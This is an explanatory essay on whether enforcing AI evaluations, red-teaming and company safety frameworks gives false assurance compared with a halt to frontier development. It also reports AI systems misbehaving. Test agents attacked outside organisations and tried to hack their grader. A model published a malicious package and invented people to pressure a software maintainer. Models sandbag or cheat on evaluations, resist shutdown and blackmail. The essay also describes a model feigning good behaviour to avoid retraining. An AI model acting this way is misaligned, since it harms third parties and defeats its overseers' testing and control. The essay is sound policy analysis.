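# The argument that enforcing current AI safety practices gives false assurance

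## The practices in question and the choice they pose

Lawmakers in the United States have proposed several laws that would require companies building the most capable AI systems to test those systems for dangerous abilities and to follow their own published safety policies. Some people who want AI development stopped object that no existing test can show a system much more capable than today's to be safe, so requiring the tests would lend official approval to dangerous work. They fear this would create false assurance, meaning confidence in a system's safety beyond what the evidence warrants.

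The objection is most awkward for someone who partly accepts it. A legislator considering co-sponsoring a testing bill, or a foundation considering funding the campaign behind it, may already believe that the tests are weak and still wonder whether a weak law is better than none. That choice is still open. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that there were no new laws eleven weeks after industry leaders called for oversight in September 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the proposals before Congress that autumn, which ranged from outside audits backed by a power to suspend development to a permanent ban on "superintelligence", roughly AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance.

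### What the companies do now

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Alaga and Schuett use a narrower definition in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They also require the model to differ from existing ones in scale, design or mix of abilities, on the grounds that researchers understand novel models least. Under either definition, today's frontier models will soon stop qualifying, so a law about frontier models will mostly govern systems that nobody had built when it passed.

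Companies examine these models in two main ways. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Testers choose a harmful ability, turn it into tasks they can score, give the model the tools it would need, and compare the result with a threshold. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early access to an outside team, ARC Evals, whose methods tested whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to unfamiliar obstacles. The team concluded that the versions it tested lacked such dangerous capabilities, but this finding did not cover other versions.

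Red-teaming is an attempt by testers to make a model or its safeguards fail. Unlike a standard evaluation, which gives every model the same tasks, a red team changes its approach as it learns what works. OpenAI commissioned a red team for GPT-4 that tried, among other things, to get the model to provide the information needed to make chemical or biological weapons. If a red team finds no failures, that does not show that the risk is low. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that the outcome depends on who is on the team, their instructions, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

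A safety framework is a company's published policy tying capability thresholds to required safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company must have stated protections in place before going further. For example, one tier of protections in Anthropic's framework, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, includes a structured mapping of the ways people might misuse the model. The company sets both the threshold and the protections, so a law that merely requires companies to follow their frameworks enforces promises they wrote themselves. Bengio and colleagues also find no established mechanism for anyone else to validate, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

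The current safety practices in dispute are evaluations, red-teaming and safety frameworks. Some proposals would go further and require a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument by the developer that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a company that wants to release a coding assistant might argue, citing evaluation results, that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. It might then argue, citing red-team results, that its monitoring would catch an attempt even if the evaluations were wrong. A reviewer could reject the argument at either step. The company may already run the same tests, but a safety case would also require it to explain what they show and convince a reviewer.

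### A mandate, pacing and a halt

A mandate is a legal duty to carry out current safety practices. Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it. A halt is a government-enforced stop to frontier development that lasts until safety can be shown. Suppose a company tests a new model and finds nothing alarming. Under a mandate alone, it may release the model the next day and start using it to build a successor the day after. Under a pacing rule, it might have to wait before using the model this way; Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Under a halt, it could not have trained the model at all.

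People use "pacing" loosely, so anyone asked to support it needs to know which version is meant. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses it to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it. He says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, puts a mandatory temporary pause on capability improvements first among its pacing options. Its milder options include requiring a company to spend at least about 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers, which would leave less for building the next model. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked for less than either of these proposals. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls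 For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi reads the letter as a request to prepare the tools for slowing down later, without changing speed now.

A halt would stop the training of new models, which goes further than blocking the release of one model. The US government has already restricted access to finished models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another after officials judged its capabilities similar. The difference matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. In the summer of 2026, AI systems that companies were still developing or testing attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a technology company that had no part in the tests.

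### Testing and stopping as one sequence

A single policy can include both testing and stopping. Alaga and Schuett set out a five-step scheme that does this. Developers first evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers are told of the failure and stop comparable work. The developer then investigates the capability and puts precautions in place. Work resumes only once set safety thresholds are met. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, ranging from a voluntary one that relies on public pressure to a legal one that requires both the tests and the pause.

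Some campaigners for a halt also want mandatory evaluations. PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* calls for regulation that requires standardised evaluations, and for a global halt to the development of ever more powerful models once the results show that they are close to becoming dangerous. Combining evaluations with a pause had wide support among specialists early on. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that leading developers should run dangerous-capability evaluations, and 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

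Part of the disagreement is about timing. The case for waiting until a test fails is that stronger models give safety researchers better material to study, and that a clear sign of danger would persuade people who now see no reason to stop. Amodei similarly argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have given researchers time but little useful to do with it, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, whereas today's models are worth studying closely. The case against waiting is that stopping takes time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares a rule that takes effect only when a dangerous model appears to a driver who heads for a cliff and plans to brake near the edge. Even a driver who can see the edge may find that the brakes work less well than expected. In the time remaining,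 governments would have to reach agreements and companies would have to protect what they had built from theft.

The threshold for triggering a pause is also unsettled. Alaga and Schuett want it to be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model. They leave open how to balance those aims. A legislator who votes for "test, then stop" without a threshold in the text leaves that decision to someone else.

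The rest of the disagreement is about whether work should continue until a test finds danger or, as under a halt, stay stopped until someone shows it is safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, work continues under the first rule but not the second. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their tests, that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies added safeguards and released the models. A rule that required proof of safety might have kept those models off the market on the same evidence, depending on whether the regulator thought the added safeguards good enough.

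A law could take a middle course by requiring a safety case for each model and stopping the developer whenever outside auditors found it unconvincing. Westover describes and opposes this arrangement, which puts the burden on the developer without a general halt. Medicines regulators work on a similar principle, which Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, call approval regulation. The government grants a licence that depends at least partly on experiments the applicant has run. They see several reasons why approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if it were simply transferred. It presupposes some agreement about which experiments would count as proof, and the dispute is about whether anyone could supply such proof for frontier AI.

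### Methods nobody has and methods nobody uses

Opponents of a mandate, including Westover, start from the insufficiency premise, which holds that no existing technique can make sufficiently capable AI safe or show that it is safe. They expect that companies under such a law would satisfy auditors, cite their approval and carry on as before. They think the law would then obstruct the halt that the situation requires.

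Supporters of enforcement can grant that the tests are poor and still argue that enforcing imperfect practices builds the monitoring and institutions a halt would need. This argument, the capacity reply, draws on Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, which argues that institutions able to govern very powerful AI take years to build, so a society that waits for the danger to arrive will not have them in time.

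The opponents' complaint often shares the name "regulatory capture" with a different one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applies the term to Amodei's proposals because, as Ya Libnan reports, large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones cannot. Westover uses it for the worry that large companies will continue to act dangerously with official approval. Sacks's complaint is a reason to regulate less, while Westover's is a reason to regulate differently and sooner.

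Two diagnoses of why AI development is unsafe underlie the argument over mandates. The first is that nobody yet knows safe methods, so even a careful developer could not build a far more capable system and be justified in calling it safe. The second is that developers know safe methods but don't use them, because the methods take time and money and competitors may skip them. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, offer both diagnoses within a few paragraphs. They blame the attacks of summer 2026 on development and testing procedures inadequate to prevent foreseeable harm, and they also describe alignment, the task of getting AI systems to behave as intended, as an unsolved technical problem.

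One way to separate the diagnoses is to ask what would have happened if the company had followed the best practice known at the time. In the Hugging Face attack, a better-sealed test environment might well have contained the AI agents. Sealing one is demanding but ordinary engineering, so that part of the failure looks like a failure to use a known method. But the agents also attacked targets they hadn't been asked to attack and, by Amodei's account, tried to hack into the system that graded their work. If no one knows how to train that behaviour out reliably, stricter adherence to existing procedure would have contained the behaviour but not eliminated it.

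People who think the main problem is that companies don't use existing safety methods will naturally want enforcement. Each company has a reason to cut corners as long as its rivals can, and a law that binds them all removes the advantage of doing so. Amodei (2026) takes a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. He wants legislation partly because he sees no other way to get every company to comply, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

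If someone thinks adequate safety methods do not exist, they will see nothing adequate to enforce. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities that safe development relies on: developing new capabilities safely, measuring how much risk they carry, and holding development back when safety requires it. If the first two fall short, only holding back remains, and its strongest form is a halt. Inadequate risk measurement alone would be reason enough to hold back for people who place the burden of proof on developers. They would refuse permission to build a system that nobody could show beforehand to be safe, even if it happened to be safe.

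Neither diagnosis automatically leads to the demand drawn from it, and both can be true at different levels of capability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi rejects Amodei's confidence that careful practice will suffice and calls the industry's best standard woefully inadequate, but he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems. Someone who agrees with both points could support enforcing known methods on current models and a halt before much stronger ones are built. That position is coherent only if enforcement does not make the halt harder to get.

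Whether to back a mandate therefore depends on four questions, best taken in this order. What does a passed test show about the model tested and about stronger future models? Who runs the tests, and what happens after a bad result? Does a mandate weaken the pressure for a halt by persuading the public or legislators that someone is dealing with the problem? Does enforcing the mandate build up the staff, access and legal powers that a halt would need? A mandate could well both weaken the pressure for a halt and make one more feasible, in which case the decision depends on how large each effect is.

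## The case against enforcement, step by step

Opponents of enforcing current safety practices rarely write their argument out in full. Some dwell on how little the tests can show, others on how companies use the results, and readers have to supply the connection. A complete version would run roughly like this:

1. No existing technique can make AI systems much stronger than today's safe, or show that they are safe.
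2. If a law requires companies to use these techniques, people will read compliance as official approval.
3. The approval will speed up dangerous work or reduce the demand for a halt.
4. Anyone worried about catastrophe should therefore seek a halt instead of a mandate.

The argument opens with the insufficiency premise, which gets most of the attention but doesn't support the conclusion by itself. Suppose a law required every developer to toss a coin before releasing a model and publish the result. Nobody could learn anything about the model's safety from it. But if everyone understood that, the law would only waste a little of each developer's time, and a campaigner for a halt would have no reason to fight it. A useless test does harm only when somebody acts differently because of it, for example if an insurer covers a company it would otherwise have refused, or a senator decides that AI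 no longer needs her attention.

The argument therefore depends on a claim about how people react to tests, and research on AI models cannot settle that claim. The reaction can be harmful even if the tests are useful. If a test caught nine in ten dangerous models and the public believed it caught all of them, the public would have false assurance about the tenth.

The word "instead" rests on a further assumption. Even if approval does all the damage that opponents fear, this shows only that a mandate has a downside. To reject the mandate, someone must also believe that the harm outweighs its benefits, including the inspectors and legal powers that the capacity reply depends on, and that defeating the mandate would bring a halt closer. A legislator who doubts this could vote for both compulsory testing and a halt.

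### Why MIRI's researchers think testing cannot be enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants an international halt, has defended the insufficiency premise at length, including in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its goals into code, and many different internal goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Similarly, an AI that learned to please its trainers might acquire a goal that merely went along with pleasing them, and might pursue it once it had the means.

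On their account, testing does not solve this problem, because every test takes place while people can still correct the system, so no test directly shows how it will behave once they can't. Engineers can learn from a rocket that explodes, but the first failure of a system able to overpower humanity may leave nobody to learn from it. A model might also behave well in tests only because misbehaving would lead its developer to retrain it.

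This argument would apply even to much better tests than today's, because it depends on whether behaviour before that point predicts behaviour after it. One reply is that AI may grow stronger in small steps. Each new model would then resemble the last one researchers had examined, and they could catch bad tendencies in time to correct them. Small steps would make the evidence more relevant, but at some point developers would still have to move from systems they can correct to systems they can't. The reply is more reassuring if the steps come slowly and researchers understand each model before a company trains the next.

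Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, also writing for MIRI, make a narrower case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities or reliably forecast those of future models, but they call evaluations valuable and recommend ways to improve them. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify*, they proposed that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of a safety case, and that regulation require a halt to development if the justification is inadequate. They thus accept something close to the insufficiency premise and still propose a kind of mandate.

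### Four ways a weak test could do harm

The numbered argument concerns harm that comes through approval, but opponents of enforcement also describe harms that don't depend on anyone misreading a test. There are at least four mechanisms, and each needs its own evidence.

Approval does harm when influential people overestimate what a passed test shows and act on that belief. *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two of the harms. People who feel safe may neglect other precautions, and a company that can already call its product safe has less reason to make it safer. The post compares this with a campaigner who gets people to eat local food and concludes that food's environmental impact is starting to be solved, although the distance food travels isn't the main issue.

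The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, states that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as safe. A passed test would give ministers and customers little false assurance if they took AISI at its word, but they might not. *The Standards Metaphor* (2026), an article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, examines how describing AI evaluations as standards can obscure important policy decisions. Companies may also encourage people to read too much into a passed test. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) treats evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques as tools that companies can use to influence the law, whatever else the techniques do.

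A mandate could reverse the burden of proof without any misreading. If work may continue until a test finds danger, the developer never has to show that a model is safe. But a mandate can cause this reversal only if developers carried the burden before it passed. In most places they don't, since nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model, so a mandate would leave the burden where it was. It might still do harm by making the existing arrangement look settled, but that is a weaker objection, and it depends on what lawmakers would otherwise have done.

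Diversion means that testing uses up money, skilled people or legislative time that would otherwise have gone into stronger law. It can happen even if everyone involved knows how weak the tests are. To prove it, critics must show that these resources are scarce and that people would have spent them on something stronger, which is hard to establish. For example, a researcher who enjoys designing tests may have no interest in lobbying. Diversion is easier to prove when a testing bill forbids stronger laws, as a federal draft in June 2026 would have done for some state laws.

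Postponement occurs when people who might have agreed to stop now agree to wait for a test result instead. It can begin before anyone has run a test, because a promise to stop later may be enough to end the discussion. The delay matters only if a stop was achievable in the meantime and the warning comes too late or never. Westover compares this danger to a driver who plans to brake near the edge of a cliff. If governments would not have agreed to stop now, waiting for a test does much less harm.

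A law would need different provisions to address each of these. Requiring a disclaimer on every test report might reduce misplaced approval, but it would not affect a clause that blocks stronger laws.

### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

Many of these charges appeared in a public exchange in October 2023. A month earlier, Anthropic had published its first responsible scaling policy, a safety framework based on an idea from ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. "Scaling" means building more capable models, mostly by using more computing power and data. Britain was about to host the first international AI safety summit, and such policies looked likely to shape what governments asked of companies.

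Critics charged that the policies misled the public, because companies could use them to make continued scaling look safe and the name itself implied that scaling could be responsible. Siméon Campos argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that the policies left out basic steps that other dangerous industries take, such as deciding how much risk is acceptable and estimating how much there is. Some critics also accused the policies' supporters of not being candid. They wrote that supporters who thought a saner world would stop scaling should say so publicly, because advocating a policy for continuing misled outsiders about what they believed.

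Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy and had earlier worked at MIRI, replied in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He objected that a simple call to pause did not specify what would allow work to resume. If developers stopped for six months and then started again, they might face much the same problem. A good scaling policy would name the capabilities that trigger a stop and the safety conditions for ending it. He also thought that companies and governments would more readily accept a pause tied to a future danger than one that began at once, and that voluntary commitments could prepare the way for law.

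Supporters of the pause disputed this description of their position. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had organised an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Some of its defenders thought the pause should last until someone showed that the risk was under control, so their version also had an exit condition. But they rejected the starting condition, because they thought the race among companies to run larger experiments without safety assurances was reason enough to stop, whatever a particular model could do.

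Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, conceded much more to the critics. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that the world was unprepared for transformative AI and that he would choose a worldwide pause if the decision were his. He was less sure about a partial pause, which would let some developers or some kinds of progress continue. He saw scaling policies as a compromise with people who did not share his fears. Someone who thinks today's models are harmless can still agree on what a company should do if a later model could help build a biological weapon. Karnofsky acknowledged that the policies carried risks but thought them manageable. He disclosed a conflict of interest, as his wife was Anthropic's president, and he later joined the company.

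Paul Christiano, who then ran the research organisation that housed ARC Evals, answered the charge about regulation most directly. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that even very good policies would not remove the risk, and that a lasting, global, well-enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce it further. He thought such a pause would be politically difficult and costly, and did not want it to be the only option under discussion. He expected scaling policies to make effective regulation more likely, and to make a pause more likely if companies could not put protections in place in time. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought the policies made effective regulation less likely.

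The disagreement was partly factual, because Hubinger's defence relied on companies keeping a promise to stop. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that a panel of reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The panel was working on the safety index of FLI, which has a side in the dispute, but the findings still count against relying on voluntary promises. They count less against a mandate that sets its own requirements, because a company cannot rewrite a statute as it can its own policy.

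Christiano's prediction did better, since regulation did come and it drew on the companies' own policies. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that legislators had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed, and so gave legal weight to voluntary frameworks while leaving their substance and verification to the companies. Christiano's side can point to the laws that now exist, but the critics can reply that these laws have the same weaknesses they had complained about in the frameworks. Nobody knows what legislators would have passed if the frameworks had never existed, so the disagreement remains unsettled.

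### The 2026 case against evaluation regimes

By 2026 the argument had moved from company policies to the organisations that test models. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March, Gabriel Alfour (2026) called their work harmful, urged people to stop investing in it and thought it plausible that the work should stop altogether. Alfour advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. His post names METR, Apollo Research (another independent tester) and AISI as leading examples of these organisations. It makes three claims, and commenters contested each one.

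The first claim is that evaluators have no workable plan for reducing risk. Apollo had published the assumptions behind its work, including that regulations require outside audits and action after a worrying result. Alfour replied that no such regulations existed and that, as far as he knew, no outside evaluation had ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model. Evaluators were therefore depending on laws that other people would have to get passed, while drawing money and attention away from that effort.

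One commenter, GenericModel, objected that regulations did exist, and listed the European Union's AI Act and laws in California, New York, Texas and South Korea. Another pointed out that the code of practice under the EU act calls for external evaluations of systemic risks. These replies address Apollo's assumption about audits better than its assumption about consequences, since a law can require a test without requiring anyone to act on the result. Other commenters thought Alfour had the order wrong. They argued that legislators find it hard to require tests nobody knows how to run, so having testers ready makes a law easier to write and pass.

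The post offers little direct evidence of diversion. One commenter who broadly agreed with it thought the money given to METR and Apollo would have done more good at groups such as Palisade. But testing can also serve advocacy. ControlAI campaigns with Palisade's report on models resisting shutdown and Anthropic's results on blackmail by AI models. Alfour considers warnings from leading experts more useful than technical results without context, but this is a judgement about priorities and does not show that evaluation itself holds back stronger law.

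The post's second claim is that AI companies should bear the burden of proof. Leading experts warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and they still disagree about how likely that is and how to make advanced AI safe. Alfour thinks that much disagreement is reason enough to stop, and that a company that wants to continue should have to prove beyond doubt that its work will not kill everyone. Evaluators instead let companies proceed until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, even though AISI itself does not claim to certify safety.

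GenericModel was more sympathetic to this but thought that evaluators had not shifted the burden of proof. In common-law countries, an activity is generally lawful until someone persuades legislators to restrict it. Sellers of medicines in the United States likewise once needed no approval, and regulators gained the power to demand proof only gradually, with public anger over a disaster helping to bring the strongest rules. The process was slightly more drawn out than the commenter described. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed about a hundred people, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide scandal.

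That history supports both sides. A weak regulator became a strong one, which is what supporters of a mandate hope for, but the big steps came after people had been hurt. Medicine could recover from its disasters and write better rules. Someone who thinks we could not recover from the first AI disaster will not find the precedent encouraging.

Another commenter added an argument missing from the post: evaluators can give false assurance even when everything they say is true. Evaluators often think they are simply reporting facts, which nobody should regret hearing. But a person who knows little about AI may worry less after hearing that a certain model cannot yet cause a certain catastrophe. The commenter thought that this person would later wish someone had pressed them to take the danger seriously.

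The third claim is that evaluators are not independent, because companies control evaluators' access to models and the two groups share staff and friends. GenericModel answered that expertise is scarce, that financial regulators also hire from the firms they oversee, and that critics should judge evaluators by their decisions. Another reader replied that belonging to the same social circle is a problem even if everyone in it acts honestly, and that a competent testing group from outside that circle would be very useful.

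Alfour mainly criticizes testing that has no legal force. The first claim, that bad results currently have no consequences, gives legislators a reason to pass a law that imposes some. The objection about burden of proof would still apply to a law that allowed work to continue by default, but it would be much weaker against one that withheld permission until the developer had made a convincing case.

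### The "stamp of approval"

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, objected even to that stricter kind of law in an essay published on 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams, their central point was that case-by-case regulation is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. They warned that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval."

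This joins the insufficiency premise to the approval mechanism, and it is closer to the numbered argument than Alfour's post is. A licensing body must approve or reject each model. If it cannot tell dangerous models from safe ones, it must either reject them all, which would amount to a halt, or approve some on inadequate evidence. Westover and Sheffield evidently expect regulators to approve models, which is a prediction about how institutions behave under pressure from a very rich industry. A regulator with a firm legal duty to reject models when in doubt might behave differently. The essay's warning is about what the proposal could create, and no frontier AI licensing regime has run long enough to test it.

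Other critics of Amodei's outline had different complaints. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thought the proposed waiting periods were too short and nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. A law can be too weak without making matters worse, so someone could agree with Yoon and still vote for it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. He noted that the one federal bill the company had supported would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block models. If he is right, the danger is what companies do while people discuss the better proposal.

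Westover and Sheffield reject case-by-case approval, but they do not oppose regulation. In an earlier essay on his website, Westover explained that "pause" had been the wrong word for what he wanted, which was regulation and coordination to relieve the pressure on companies to race. Their organisation has also published an alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, it asks the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with measures to stop either from cheating, while the industry builds what it needs to develop AI safely. Semafor's columnist found the proposal serious but thought the political cooperation it requires read like a fairy tale. A campaigner who rejects a mandate in the hope of such an agreement gives up more the less likely the agreement is.

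### Opposing a mandate, ignoring it or asking for more

People who accept the insufficiency premise draw three different conclusions about what to do. Some oppose mandates, which is the conclusion of the numbered argument. This position requires the most support, because the harm from a mandate has to outweigh the value of everything it might build. A legislator who votes against a testing bill because it falls short of a halt is voting with colleagues who want no regulation at all, and if the bill fails, companies can carry on without even the tests. Opposition makes sense if defeating the bill would leave room for a stronger one soon, or if the bill would do harm that a later law could not easily undo.

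Others ignore mandates, and need only believe that their time is better spent on something else. Alfour's *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) gives one reason to think so. Alfour, who originated a ControlAI programme to inform the public and lawmakers directly, writes that most of them have never heard of superintelligence, the extinction risk or what it would take to prevent either. He thinks many policy organisations worry too much about persuasion and respectability when the first task is to tell people. A foundation could accept this and fund that work without taking a position on a testing bill. Legislators can't stay out of it as easily, because they will eventually have to vote.

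The remaining group welcomes mandates but also works for something stronger. Karnofsky and Christiano took roughly this view of scaling policies in 2023, and Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is broadly in line with it. PauseAI also belongs to this group, since it asks for both required evaluations and a global halt. The group's position assumes that a weak law will not prevent a strong one, and some bills give reason to doubt that.

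The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, divided safety advocates for this reason. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far. Developers would have to hire licensed auditors to judge both whether a company was following its own framework and whether its precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. An aide to Trahan said the version they planned to introduce would require companies to do what the auditors thought necessary.

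In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Anton Leicht argued that this was worth accepting because the law would start building the federal institutions needed to govern AI, and waiting for a better bill from a future Congress would mean losing time. Opponents could answer that states had passed frontier safety laws while Congress had passed none. Transformer predicted that the bill would stall anyway, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders also had doubts.

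## Judging what a passed test shows

Suppose a company has its new model try to break into a simulated computer network, the model fails, and the company announces that the model could not carry out a serious cyberattack. The announcement may be right, but the test shows only that the model failed in this simulation. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions needed to draw the broader conclusion, three for judging an existing model and another seven for judging its successors. Most of them concern whether the testers thought of every danger, chose tasks that track those dangers, got the model to do its best, and would foresee trouble in time.

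How easily anyone can justify these assumptions depends on whether a person or the model itself would cause the harm. To rule out misuse, testers have to be better than the person misusing the model at getting dangerous work out of it, which is a hard but definite standard. If the model might do harm on its own initiative, testers have to keep up with the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify the assumptions about existing models for misuse, but did not see how anyone could do so for autonomous harm.

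### The assumptions and how they have aged

Testers start from a threat model, an account of the harms a system might cause and how. It has to be complete, because testers don't test for dangers they haven't thought of. In 2026 Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its review that September, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audit had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and offered no permitted way to win. It has since added one, and thinks other gaps are likely.

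Those were failures to foresee what a model might do on its own. For misuse, the assumption is easier to justify for some opponents than for others. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* suggests that testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a hostile state, whose real abilities are secret.

Testers can't ask a model to attack a real power station, so they use stand-in tasks, called proxies. Failure on a proxy is reassuring only if any model that could do the real thing could also do the proxy. For a few years developers applied this reasoning to quite simple tests, assuming that a model that couldn't pass a biology quiz was very unlikely to be able to help anyone build a bioweapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that by early 2025 there were few such tests that models still failed. One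 set of biology tests came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model was scoring 75% on its section about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts.

Models are also passing cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes two that completed nearly all of the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since an attack involves much more than a quiz does. But the company can no longer cite the model's failure as evidence of safety, so it needs a harder proxy or a different argument.

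The assumption about elicitation, or getting a model to do its best, looked weak in 2024 and looks weaker now. Barnett and Thiergart's example was GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a standard test. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. More recently, the problem has been how long testers let a model work. AISI has warned that tests with small computing budgets may understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

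A test can understate a model's abilities if it stops the model too early. AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has the protections of a well-run company and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research section in a median time of 15.4 hours, using 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) at a cost of $168. In its earlier test suite, AISI had capped each task at 2.5 million tokens. If it had applied the same cap here, the median run would have ended after about a thirtieth of the tokens it used, and AISI would have recorded a failure.

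A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on examples of the task may reveal the hidden ability, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has invented. Cheating, by contrast, may make a model look more capable than it is. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The remaining assumption matters most for a law about future models. Testers hope that a milder, precursor ability will appear well before the dangerous one, leaving time to add protections or stop. On Zero Energy there was no middle stage. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. There had been some warning on easier networks, where another model finished a 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts in May. But people who planned by the published trend would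 still have underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models it tested exceeded that trend too.

A precursor also has to appear before the model can do harm inside the company. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The company had worried about long tasks on live networks, which are hard to test in a day.

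### Predicting what a model will choose to do

Once a model can do something dangerous, its developer has to argue that it won't, or that safeguards would stop it. Tests of whether a model will misbehave are newer than tests of what it can do, and AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls them nascent. In December 2025 AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, but seven months later AISI found such behaviour in its own laboratory.

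In July 2026, to compare two simulated networks, AISI had seven models attempt hacking challenges in them, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs a model acted against real people or organisations, and AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious sequence, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

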